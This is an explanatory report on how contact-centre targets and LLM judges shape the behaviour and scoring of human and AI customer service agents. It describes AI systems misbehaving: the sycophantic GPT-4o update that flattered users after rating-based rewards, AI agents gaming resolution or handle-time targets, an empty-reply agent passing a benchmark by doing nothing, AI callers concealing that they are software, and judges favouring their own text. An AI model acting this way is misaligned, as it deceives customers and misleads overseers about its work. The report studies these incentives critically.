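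Companies increasingly use AI to build their customer service agents. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a business's records, a client with requirements and some existing code, and asked them to build a customer service agent. The best set-up, using Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations. The coding agents communicated almost nothing to the client and tended to deliver the first design that ran. Such coding agents would probably learn that the client preferred a transfer to a wrong answer only if the score reflected it.

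Evasion isn't necessarily easier for an AI agent than for a person. A developer who trains an AI agent to be honest changes every conversation at once, which no employer can do with a workforce, and the agent's cost of evasion could then be well above 4. The behaviour behind each target is better evidence than the model's assumptions.

### Handle time

Official audits have found human agents hurrying callers, though not necessarily because of a target. Government auditors listened to 831 calls to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found staff discourteous in 51 of them, which could mean rushing taxpayers off the phone, talking over them or using an unprofessional tone (Washington Times, 2025). Two dozen other callers spent at least 15 minutes on hold.

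The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) also found that the IRS had no systematic process for tracking why calls dropped. TIGTA (2025) explains that reports of dropped calls generally came from employees, so an agent who cut off a caller would usually be the one expected to report it. In a later audit, TIGTA (2026) recommended that staff document every type of dropped or disconnected call. The IRS agreed, but a rule like this still relies on agents to report honestly.

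Call Centre Helper's *20 Sneaky Tricks That Call Centre Agents Use to Avoid Calls* describes a more deliberate version. An agent presses mute and pretends there is a fault on the line until the customer hangs up, then goes to the back of the queue for the next call. This is the model's evasive ending, and the customer may have to ring again. The article is trade-press advice and doesn't measure how often this happens. Agents who want a rest can use the same trick to lengthen a call, so a low handle time doesn't reliably identify those who use it.

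Targets for punctuality can also take priority over accuracy. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 test calls to the country's tax agency. Agents answered general questions about individual taxes correctly 17% of the time, and questions about benefits or business taxes a little over half the time. Accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's performance evaluation, and the agency gave more weight to whether agents kept to their schedules for shifts and breaks.

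Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict poor accuracy under that evaluation. But agents were much more accurate on questions about a caller's own account, according to the auditors' news release, *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres are not providing taxpayers with timely and accurate information*. If the agency evaluated those calls the same way, something other than the weights must explain the difference, such as how easily agents could look up the answer.

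A time target can also lead an AI agent to cut conversations short. The Chinese lender's AI callers, for example, tried to end the call when a borrower shouted or complained. A modern agent rewarded for short conversations could answer immediately instead of asking which of the customer's two accounts has the problem.

The best argument for using handle time as a target is that other people are waiting. Callers to the Canadian tax agency waited 31 minutes on average in 2024–25, and only 18% reached an agent within 15 minutes. Long calls also aren't necessarily thorough. When the auditors made general enquiries, they spent about 17 minutes with an agent, 27% of it on hold. In a sample of recorded calls about individual taxes and benefits, checking identity with personal questions took five minutes on average, compared with two when the system sent a code to the caller's phone. A manager who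 tracks handle time can find ways like this to shorten calls without rushing anyone.

This is a stronger reason to track time across the centre than to grade individuals on it. It applies even less to AI agents, because software can hold many conversations at once, so a longer one doesn't have to keep the next customer waiting.

### Containment and resolution

Organisations can meet a service target by keeping callers away from staff. A 2017 audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the tax agency had blocked many calls so that it could answer 80% of the rest within two minutes. The agency later loosened the target. In 2024–25, it sent about 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering the option of an agent. Under a containment target, each of those callers who gave up in the automated service would count as a success.

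An accurate figure can leave out many of the people a target is supposed to help. *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), a report by the US agency's inspector general, confirmed the agency's published average wait of about seven minutes for September 2025. That average included a wait of zero minutes for anyone who accepted the first offer of a callback, although callbacks took about an hour. People who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes. The agency also counted callers handled by automation as "served", but offered its post-call survey only to those who had spoken to an employee. Its finding that 87% of respondents had their issue resolved on first contact therefore excludes the automated calls, which averaged almost 2.9 million a month. The auditors didn't accuse anyone of gaming the figures, and callers may well prefer a callback to an hour on hold.

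Levin (2026), founder of the voice-agent company Regal, claims that such agents have containment rates above 97%, "on par with top-performing human agents". Human agents don't have containment rates in the usual sense, so Levin may mean the share of calls that one person finishes without a transfer. But that figure doesn't measure how many calls ended with the problem solved.

#### How vendors bill for a customer who leaves

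Resolution is a better target, but it has to be defined. When a vendor charges per resolution, the definition also determines the bill. Intercom charges $0.99 for each outcome its AI agent, Fin, achieves. Under Fin's billing rules, an outcome includes an "assumed resolution", in which the customer receives an answer and then leaves without asking for more help. This explicitly includes customers who leave because the answer was frustrating. SparrowDesk, another vendor, also bills when a customer leaves silently. Zendesk has a language model read the conversation first and charges only if the model judges that the agent met the customer's request.

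| What happens after the AI agent's last message | Fin | SparrowDesk | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves silently after an answer | Billed after 24 hours | Billed after 24 hours | Billed after 72 hours if the model confirms a resolution |
| Customer asks for a person | Generally not billed | Not billed after a handover | Not billed if a person finishes the job |

Suppose an AI agent on Fin's terms has 1,000 conversations. In 300 the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 400 the customer leaves silently, and in 300 the customer asks for a person. The first two groups count as resolved, so the resolution rate is 70% and the outcomes cost $693. If half of the silent customers had given up, the agent solved only 50% of the problems, and paying for those alone would have cost $495.

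Under Fin's rules, if the customer doesn't reply, Intercom earns $0.99 when the agent has guessed at an answer but nothing when it has asked a clarifying question. A developer who tuned the agent for revenue would therefore favour guessing in some doubtful cases. Nothing in the rules shows that Intercom has done this, and it has reasons not to, since a customer who receives a bad guess may ask for a person, and a client who sees enough bad guesses may cancel.

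The rules can also discourage staff from helping. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a 2025 thread on Intercom's user forum, a client posting as bosbeest describes supporting photo equipment at busy venues such as theme parks. When Fin gave a wrong answer, staff wanted to step in immediately, but if they did so before the customer asked for help, Intercom counted the conversation as a resolution by Fin and charged for it. To avoid the charge, staff had to let a stressed customer work through the wrong steps first. According to bosbeest, Intercom explained that the rule stops clients from interrupting good answers to avoid paying. An Intercom engineer agreed that stepping in should count as good judgement and passed the complaint on. Under Fin's published rules, Intercom still charges for an answer if a member of staff joins before the customer has asked for more help.

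Zendesk's bill and its main performance figure now use different definitions of a resolution. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automated resolution rate used to include only "verified" resolutions, which the language model had confirmed. Since May 2026 it has also included "contained" resolutions, which can be conversations that failed the check. If 300 of 1,000 conversations are verified and another 200 are contained, the rate rises from 30% to 50% with no change in the agent. Zendesk told clients to expect an increase and shows the two categories separately, so managers can still work out the old figure, but a manager who sees only the headline rate would think the agent had improved.

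#### An agent that does nothing

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer service test in which one language model plays the customer and an AI agent tries to help, using a company's tools and following its rules. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. This catches an agent that promises a refund without issuing it, which a reviewer with only the transcript could miss.

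However, it didn't always catch an agent that failed to respond. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty messages. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the simulated customers wanted things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result was an unchanged database, so the agent could pass these tasks by doing nothing, even though a real customer would have received neither a new ticket nor an explanation.

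A company choosing between those two agents by score would have picked the silent one. Today's agents are far more capable than the GPT-4o version, but that doesn't fix the flaw in the scoring. The test needed to require an explanation as well as the correct database entry.

#### The case for paying by resolution

Fin's *How to Evaluate AI Agents for Customer Service* argues that paying per resolution aligns the vendor's interests with the client's. A vendor that charges per conversation earns the same whether or not it helps. The paper also distinguishes resolution from deflection, which means sending a customer to a help article without finding out whether it worked. Both points are reasonable. Silence is often a good sign, though, since a customer who has just learned the opening hours has little reason to write back. Counting only confirmed resolutions would therefore miss many successes.

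Fin also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, so a bad answer can cost it money. A customer who gives up on the chat and phones instead may not trigger that rule. Zendesk's check is stricter when a customer goes silent, but it evaluates the text of the conversation, which can't show whether a promised refund arrived.

In their work on job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. In a contact centre, an AI agent with a strong resolution target could handle card replacements, which a database can confirm, while people on mostly fixed pay handle disputes. Giving both the same resolution target would lose the advantage of dividing the work this way.

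### Customer satisfaction

With human agents, a centre can raise its satisfaction figures, intentionally or not, by surveying callers who are more likely to be satisfied. The Canadian tax agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that this figure came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls and left out everyone who never reached an agent. Complaints about the contact centres had risen 145% in three years.

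The best-documented case of approval going wrong as a target for AI is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released in late April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift worse.

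OpenAI's updated model did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It relied on the test results and released the update, then began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

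In the model's terms, a correct answer and an agreeable one both earn a thumbs-up, and the agreeable one can be much easier to produce. An AI customer service agent trained on satisfaction scores might learn to tell angry customers that a fee is outrageous and that they will surely get it back. A human agent can do the same, but has to face the customer's next call or leave it to a colleague. The ChatGPT episode can't show how large this effect would be in a contact centre, because ChatGPT is a general assistant and OpenAI had made several changes at once.

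Dropping satisfaction altogether would be a mistake. In Alibaba's experiment, ratings were the main sign that customers were less happy with the AI agent. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Low ratings therefore help identify which conversations to investigate, even where high ratings would be a poor training reward.

### Empathy wording

Scorecards often give marks for acknowledging a customer's feelings. A human agent can earn these marks by reciting "I understand how frustrating this must be" without meaning it. Nobody knows how common this is, because insincere calls are much harder for auditors to count than rude ones.

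An AI agent can put the same empathic sentence in every reply with almost no effort, and some LLM judges score such wording too generously. The bigger danger is that the agent goes from acknowledging a feeling to endorsing it. The updated GPT-4o validated people's doubts and fuelled their anger, and a reviewer looking for warm phrases could have scored some of those replies highly. An AI agent that agrees with a customer's mistaken belief about a bill may sound more empathic than one that explains the charge.

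Even so, a courtesy item sets a minimum standard that human representatives don't always meet, as the IRS calls show. After listening to those calls, TIGTA recommended yearly refresher training on professional and courteous service for all representatives. Reciting a sympathetic phrase is still better than talking over a taxpayer. If an AI agent almost never falls below that minimum, extra marks for warmth mainly reward it for adding sympathetic phrases.

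### Script adherence

Agents can follow a procedure perfectly and still serve the customer badly. In one call the Canadian auditors reviewed, an agent spent nine minutes asking security questions of a 90-year-old who was struggling to find and remember the answers, then remarked that the process was taking too long. The agent would rightly get all 15 points for the identity check on the invented scorecard. The code sent by phone was a better solution, but individual agents can't introduce it.

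Software can follow a script without fail and still give wrong answers. The same tax agency had a chatbot called Charlie that followed fixed rules. According to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), the auditors found that it gave correct information about a third of the time. That was better than the human agents' 17% on individual taxes, if the questions were comparable.

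A reply can look compliant and still be wrong, as in the best-known legal case on chatbot errors. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to the airline's policy page, which said that customers could not apply after the trip. A reviewer using a checklist could have marked the reply as courteous, with a deadline and a link to the policy.

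In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

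Moffatt had also phoned an Air Canada employee, who estimated the reduced fare at about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee had explained whether customers could apply after travelling. That call would pass a scorecard that marks only the accuracy of what an agent states, although explaining that rule might have prevented the dispute. In its 2026 recommendations to the IRS, TIGTA also stressed that staff need to ask probing questions. Rewarding agents for finding out what the customer is about to do would help more than adding another mark for following the closing script.

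Holmstrom and Milgrom give a good argument for scripts. When an employer can't measure performance well, it can restrict what workers do instead of rewarding results. A required statement about fees is easy to check and protects a customer who doesn't know what to ask. People disagree about how much freedom agents should keep. In *The Pressure Is on for AI Agents*, an opinion article in Smart Customer Service, the analyst Rebecca Wettemann argues that if a company's best human agents can make exceptions to policy, its AI agents should be able to as well. That would help some customers, but if people discover wording that persuades an AI agent to waive a fee, thousands can use it the same day, while an employee's misjudged exception usually affects one account.

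### Disclosing that the agent is software

A rubric line for rapport or natural conversation can reward an AI agent for passing as human. Luo and colleagues found in 2019 that sales fell 80% when an AI caller disclosed that it was an AI, so a company that ranked AI callers by sales would have put one that didn't disclose this far ahead of an otherwise identical one that did. Human agents face no such choice, so a shared rapport or sales target creates a reason to conceal only for AI agents.

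Later results suggest that the penalty for disclosure is often much smaller. Jabarian and Henkel's voice agent introduced itself as an AI, yet job applicants scored it about as highly as human interviewers. In the European debt-collection study, ratings differed only slightly between the human and AI assistants. Neither study repeats the 2019 test, because job applicants want something from the caller and the readers in the debt-collection study had no debt of their own at stake. The penalty may still be largest in cold sales calls.

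The law limits how far companies can act on this incentive. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A California law that took effect in 2019 is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it may not cover an AI agent answering a billing question by phone.

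A scorecard can treat disclosure as a required statement, like a notice about fees, and score it separately from warmth. If disclosure is worth only a few points, an AI agent that hides what it is could make them up through better rapport. Failing the agent automatically for not disclosing would prevent that. But disclosure doesn't excuse mistakes. Both sides in the Air Canada case accepted that Moffatt hadn't been chatting with an employee, and the airline still had to pay for the wrong answer.

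## Whether an automated judge treats people and machines alike

Contact centres that score every conversation usually use an LLM judge. Even if the same model grades both human and AI agents, it can score work of the same quality differently.

A judge can be inaccurate without being unfair to either side. Suppose careful human reviewers would give a centre's staff an average of 80 and its AI agent 78. A judge that gives them 72 and 70 is eight points too strict with both, and the comparison survives. A judge that gives them 72 and 75 is also too strict with both, but it puts the AI agent ahead. The bias in a comparison is the difference between the two errors:

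bias towards AI = (judge − reviewers, for AI agents) − (judge − reviewers, for human agents)

In the second case this is −3 − (−8), or 5 points in the AI agent's favour. To measure it, researchers need the same judge and the same reviewers to grade both kinds of agent. Two studies from 2026 each cover one kind. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI tested judges on human agents. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, by Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, tested them on AI agents at Sprinklr, which also sells customer service software.

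### From a transcript to a verdict

If the conversation was a phone call, speech-recognition software first turns the recording into text and marks who is speaking. The scoring system then assembles a prompt, the text given to the judge. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues used a prompt containing instructions to act as an expert in call-centre quality, one question from the scorecard, notes on how to answer it, and the whole transcript. The calls in their test averaged 20 minutes and 196 turns.

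The model writes its reply in a fixed order:

1. It lists passages from the conversation that bear on each note.
2. It combines them into a rationale.
3. It gives a confidence figure from 0 to 100.
4. It answers the question, usually with yes or no.

Ordinary software can then pick out the answer, convert it to points and add up the lines of the scorecard.

Each part of a language model's reply depends on the parts before it. If the list of passages contains several warm phrases but omits a wrong refund date, the rationale and the verdict that follow will probably be favourable. The model generates its confidence figure the same way, so a figure of 90 doesn't mean the judge is right nine times in ten.

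The notes can matter as much as the question. Under Observe.AI's notes on active listening, an agent should acknowledge the issue, confirm understanding and explicitly offer to help. An AI agent can do all of this in one sentence, such as "I understand that your card hasn't arrived, and I'd be happy to help." A person who asks "Did you move house in March?" may have listened better and already guessed the cause, but hasn't done any of the listed things. A judge that follows the notes closely could pass the AI agent and fail the person, even if the model itself has no bias.

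Other notes could count against AI agents. One sign that an agent failed to match the customer's tone is communication that felt "robotic, scripted, or overly formal". A person who reads from a script can fail this too, but an AI agent comes close to losing the point simply because it is a machine.

The verdict can also depend on the judge's instructions when there is little evidence. Under the notes for customer experience, the agent passes unless the customer shows dissatisfaction. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues wrote a separate set of instructions to make judges fairer, which requires a "no" whenever the transcript lacks explicit evidence. If a customer says very little, the agent could therefore pass under the notes but fail under the other instructions.

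### What the transcript leaves out

A phone call's transcript leaves out what happened in other systems and much of the call itself. Singh and colleagues list long silences, interruptions, people talking over each other, and customers' failed attempts to interrupt the agent. Any of these can make a customer repeat a request or hang up.

Scoring a call from its transcript can favour either side. A human agent who uses plain words in a kind voice gets no credit for the tone. An AI agent that pauses for three seconds before every answer seems as quick as one that replies at once.

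Speech recognition also adds errors. In the Observe.AI calls, the software made about 11 word errors for every 100 words spoken. One human agent's explanation appears as "payments are completed are is soon unable able to cancel our refund". The agent was probably much easier to follow on the phone. If a centre saves the text that an AI agent generates before turning it into speech, the AI agent's side of the transcript won't have these errors.

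Errors in transcribing the customer's words may distort the comparison more. Singh and colleagues found that speech recognition failed most on names, order numbers, phone numbers, and email and web addresses. Even when telecoms customers gave a phone number in the requested format, the software often transcribed it incorrectly, which led to repeated prompts and more transfers to staff.

The same speech recognition error can lower a human agent's score and hide an AI agent's mistake. Suppose a customer says that an order number ends in 15 and the transcription software writes 50. A human agent who heard 15 looks up the right order, but the judge may mark the correct answer as a mistake because it doesn't match the transcript. An AI agent that works from the same transcript looks up the order ending in 50, and the judge may pass its wrong answer unless the customer objects. A centre can avoid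 missing the AI agent's mistake by transcribing the recording again with different software, though that may introduce new errors.

### Changing details that should not matter

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues took 3,000 real transcripts of human agents and made versions that differed in one respect, such as the agent's name or how politely the agent spoke. A separate model checked that each rewording kept the meaning. Eighteen models then answered yes/no questions from a set of 30 about the versions.

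The main result is the flip rate:

flip rate = pairs of versions that got different verdicts ÷ pairs compared

If 100 calls each have an original, a neutral and a very polite version, each call gives three pairs of versions, for 300 pairs in total. If the judge gives the two versions different verdicts in 21 of those pairs, the flip rate is 7%. Averaged over all the changes, the rate ranged from 5.4% for the most consistent model to 13.0% for the least consistent. The rates below are averages across the 18 models.

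| What differed between the versions | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the judge graded the same transcript again) | 3.8% |
| Agent's name, suggesting a different ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Strength of empathy | 7.9% |
| Agent's past scores, added above the transcript | 9.0% |
| Customer's status, such as VIP, added above the transcript | 9.6% |
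| Agent's name together with cultural expressions | 9.7% |
| Earlier coaching notes, added above the transcript | 16.4% |

Judges change some verdicts even when they grade the same transcript twice, so politeness accounts for only about 3 points of its 6.9% flip rate, and empathy for about 4 points of its 7.9%. If the lines of a scorecard flip independently, a 6.9% flip rate gives a six-line yes/no scorecard about a 35% chance (1 − 0.931⁶) of at least one changed line. Grading the same transcript twice would change at least one line about 21% of the time.

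The 16.4% comes from coaching notes, such as a comment that the agent needed more empathy, although the study's abstract attributes it to "historical performance". Past scores alone had a much smaller effect. Coaching notes are normally about people, so showing them to the judge exposes human agents to a source of error that an AI agent may not face. A centre can remove this source of error by leaving the notes out of the prompt.

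#### What a flip rate can and can't tell a manager

AI agents tend to be polite and to express sympathy readily, so the figures for politeness and empathy are the most relevant to comparing them with human staff. But a flip rate only measures how many verdicts change, not which way. Suppose extra politeness changes 30 verdicts in 1,000. If all 30 go from fail to pass, the polite agent's pass rate rises by 3 percentage points. If 15 go each way, its pass rate stays the same. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues don't report which way the verdicts moved, so their study shows that politeness affects judges but not whether they reward it.

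Some of the flips may also be justified. The researchers count every flip as a sign of unfairness, but their questions include whether the agent matched the customer's tone. A colder rewording should sometimes change that answer, though not the answer to whether the agent solved the problem. The flip rates combine both kinds of question.

Style had a larger effect in a second test, in which eight models graded 1,200 artificial conversations. The flip rate was 7.7% for politeness, 9.6% for empathy and 10.9% for formality. These conversations were much shorter, averaging 36 turns, so each reworded sentence made up more of what the judge read, which may explain the larger effect. If so, style could matter more in a brief chat than in a 20-minute call.

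An accurate judge is not necessarily consistent. On average, the 18 models matched the majority verdict of three trained people 82% of the time. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini had similar accuracy, at 79% and 81%, but their flip rates were 10.9% and 6.3%. Within a model family, larger versions generally flipped less often.

Claude Sonnet 4, the most consistent model, may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to check whether the rewordings kept their meaning. They discarded any that failed, including 16% to 20% of those with ethnic or religious expressions, which may have removed some of the changes most likely to alter that model's own verdicts. People who reviewed the remaining versions agreed that at least 97% had kept their meaning, but the check could still have favoured Claude Sonnet 4.

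Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told eight of the models to ignore the agent's identity, history and style. The flip rate fell by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points for seven of them and rose slightly for the other. That instruction suits factual questions, but a centre can't use it for the courtesy line of the rubric, because that line is supposed to measure politeness and tone.

### Judges that grade AI agents

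Singh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 grade 242 voice conversations with AI agents, 120 in retail and 122 in telecoms. Three trained people graded the same conversations using the same definitions. They could compare each conversation with an ideal version and took roughly 24 to 36 minutes per case.

The automated judges rated the AI agents more harshly on user experience than the human raters did. The judges' scores were about twice as high, and a higher score means a worse experience, because the appendix defines the score as a count of how often customers had to repeat, correct or restate something.

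The safety scores need the same care. One is the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations and charges, that the agent took only after the customer had explicitly agreed. Another measures how consistently the agent asked for confirmation when required. A higher score is better on both.

| Measure, as the appendix defines it | Sector | Human score | Judges' scores | Harder on the AI agent |
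|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer had to repeat things (high is bad) | Telecoms | 0.22 | 0.43–0.44 | Judges |
| | Retail | 0.22 | 0.45–0.48 | Judges |
| Irreversible actions taken only after agreement (high is good) | Telecoms | 0.99 | 0.19–0.20 | Judges |
| | Retail | 0.69 | 0.43–0.51 | Judges |
| Confirmation requested when needed (high is good) | Telecoms | 0.86 | 0.19–0.20 | Judges |
| | Retail | 0.59 | 0.40–0.47 | Judges |
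| Goal reached despite a speech-recognition error (high is good) | Telecoms | 0.05 | 0.27–0.32 | People |
| | Retail | 0.24 | 0.46–0.51 | People |

Singh and colleagues conclude the opposite about safety. They write that humans were stricter and recorded "far more safety events", apparently taking a high score to mean more failures. That reading is hard to reconcile with their definitions. It would also mean that the agents mishandled nearly every irreversible action in the telecoms conversations, where the human score was 0.99.

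The explanation given for the gap also fits better with the automated judges being stricter. In some telecoms cases, such as a locked SIM card, the safe response was to transfer the customer to a person. The automated judges sometimes gave the agent credit for this and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the task. Human graders could see that the transfer was correct.

The human scores in the table come from only one of the three annotators, so the results depend on that person's grading. The choice of annotator makes little difference for repetition, because all three gave averages between 0.17 and 0.26 in every set of conversations, well below the judges' scores. The telecoms safety gap also holds for all three, since every annotator's average was at least 0.78 and the judges' averages were below 0.3. In retail, one annotator's average for requesting confirmation was lower than GPT-4.1's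 in one set of conversations, so the direction of that gap is less certain.

The judges' apparent leniency about speech-recognition errors is the least reliable result. In one set of retail conversations, the three annotators gave scores of 0.20, 0.65 and 0.26 for reaching the goal after an error. If the second annotator's scores were used for comparison, the judges would be stricter than the human in that set.

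The human data also has problems. One annotator's retail averages are identical on all 12 measures in three different sets of conversations, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Two annotators averaged more than 1 on a measure that the appendix defines as a fraction. Because Singh and colleagues compared averages, not individual conversations, an automated judge and a person with the same average may have failed different calls.

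Both judges had trouble following an error through a conversation. Recovering from an error takes at least one turn by definition, but in telecoms GPT-4.1's counts averaged 0.42 turns and GPT-5's averaged 0.93, compared with 1.67 for the annotator. To count correctly, a judge has to find where the error began, follow it through later turns and recognise when the agent fixed it. People found this difficult too, and in one set their averages ranged from 1.3 to 4.9. Newer models may well do better.

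Since no human agents took part, these results can't show whether the judges are biased against AI agents. The judges might be just as strict with a person who transferred a locked-SIM case.

### A preference for machine-written text

In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) studied judges' preferences more directly by having models choose between human and machine writing. They took advertisements for 109 products and the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write alternative versions from the same information. They then gave various models a human and a machine version together and required them to recommend one product or paper.

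A small group of research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each version. The table shows how often GPT-4 and the assistants chose the machine version. It excludes the assistants' "no preference" answers.

| Text | GPT-4's choices | Assistants' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertisements by GPT-3.5 | 62% | 34% |
| Product advertisements by GPT-4 | 88% | 30% |
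| Paper abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 53% |
| Paper abstracts by GPT-4 | 77% | 65% |

Models also favoured text written by other models. Mixtral 8x22B, from a different developer, chose GPT-4's advertisements over the human ones about 95% of the time. The order of the options also affected some models. GPT-4 chose whichever product came first about 75% of the time, so Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders. A model that always picked the first option would then choose machine text exactly half the time, so favouring the first option probably hid some of the preference for machine text.

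Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a similar preference with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Models read the rest of each résumé and wrote a new summary for the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 67% to 82% for the main models after controlling for quality. This isn't the share of choices that went to the model's own text. If p is the chance that a model chooses its own summary over an equally good human one, the bias is

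p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A bias of 67% therefore means that the model chose its own summary about 84% of the time, and a bias of 82% means 91%. Xu and colleagues report a range of 68% to 92% in the abstract of a conference version, so the size of the bias depends on the version of the analysis.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

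Choosing a judge from a different developer than the AI agent removes any preference for the model's own writing and helps with the commercial conflict of interest that Kaizo warns about, but it may do little to make scoring fairer to human agents. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own summaries to human ones but had no consistent preference for them over other models' summaries. Together with Mixtral's choices, this suggests that some judges favour machine writing in general. DeepSeek-V3, however, also favoured its own text over that of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

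### Whether the machine's text is simply better

A preference for machine writing may not be bias, because machine writing is often clearer and a judge should prefer clearer writing. The human résumé summaries ranged from 3 words to 1,216, so some were probably poor. In the abstracts experiment, people also preferred GPT-4's versions, though less often than GPT-4 did. Laurito and colleagues accept that the models may simply have written better abstracts and call the result of that experiment inconclusive.

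The advertisements are harder to explain this way, because the research assistants preferred the human versions by about two to one. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which machine-style prose makes a model favour whatever the prose describes. They think it less likely, though possible, that the models are better than people at choosing products. Their human comparison supports the halo explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because it was small and used research assistants instead of real customers.

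Xu and colleagues tried to separate quality from preference in two ways. They adjusted statistically for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé, and they asked 18 people to compare summaries without knowing the source. Researchers can then check how often the model chose the summaries that people judged better. If the model judges only quality, it should choose those summaries equally often whether it or a person wrote them.

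Both checks could miss differences in quality. A summary can have the right length and vocabulary and still describe somebody badly, and only three people judged each kind of comparison, with 30 pairs each. But the missed differences would have to be very large to explain why a model chose its own text in more than four cases out of five.

How much the objection matters depends on which line of the quality scorecard is being marked. An AI agent that explains a fee more clearly than a person does deserves a better mark for communication, but not for correct information unless the explanation is also true. A halo effect would do the most harm on the correct-information line, because fluent writing could make a judge less likely to notice a wrong answer.

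The judges in these experiments chose between two texts, whereas a contact-centre judge normally grades one conversation at a time and answers a narrow question about it. This leaves less room for a general preference. The closest evidence from single grading is Chen and colleagues' study of scientific reviews, where most of the AI-written reviews' lead disappeared after adjusting for length and conference. But a preference for machine prose might be stronger for calls than for résumés, because a transcript of somebody thinking aloud on the phone, with speech-recognition errors added, is less like machine prose than a carefully written résumé.

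The models in the résumé and advertisement experiments are now old, the newest dating from around the end of 2024, but better models won't necessarily be more neutral. In the résumé experiment, self-preference was especially strong in the larger models, even though larger models were generally more consistent judges in the Observe.AI study. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17% to 63% in relative terms, either by telling the judge to ignore who wrote the text or by taking a majority vote that included smaller models. This suggests that how a company sets up its judge matters as well as which model it chooses.

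### Telling the judge who was speaking

In both of those experiments, the model chose without being told who had written each text. Labels can have the opposite effect. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) describes an experiment by Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals, with texts inspired by Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in many styles. They asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a particular style. Sometimes they labelled the AI's text as human and the human's text as AI.

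Both people and models rated the same text higher when it was labelled as written by a human, and the models' bias was 2.5 times as strong. Martin and Haverals suggest that models have learned a cultural assumption that machine creativity is worth less. That assumption may be weaker for refund questions than for literary style.

These findings are compatible, because wording and labels can push a score in different directions. Suppose a person and an AI agent do equally good work. A judge adds w points for machine-style wording and, if it knows that the agent is software, subtracts d points:

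AI agent's lead = w when the judge doesn't know, and w − d when it does

In an invented example where w is 4 and d is 6, the AI agent leads by 4 points without a label and trails by 2 with one. Two companies could therefore use the same judge on the same conversations and reach opposite conclusions if only one tells the judge which agent is software.

Companies may unintentionally reveal to the judge that an agent is AI. The judge that Laskar and colleagues describe receives the AI agent's instructions and a log of its actions, which make it obvious that the agent is software. The definitions in the Sprinklr study mention speech-recognition errors and failures of the agent's tools. Those judges probably had enough information to identify the agents as AI. This may have contributed to their strict grading, but Singh and colleagues didn't test a version that hid that information.

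Removing the label may not hide the agent's identity. In the diabetes study by Guo and colleagues, specialists could usually identify the source without a label. A language model could probably also notice an AI agent's regular phrasing or a person's hesitations.

None of these studies changed only the label on a customer service transcript from "human agent" to "AI agent". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues came closest. They kept the conversation the same and changed the description of the human agent, for example from a trainee with two weeks' experience to a senior adviser with seven years'. The description should have been irrelevant, but the flip rate on the artificial conversations was 6.1%. Some of those verdicts would have changed on a second grading anyway. The difference between a human and an AI agent is much bigger than a difference in seniority, and it could have a larger effect.

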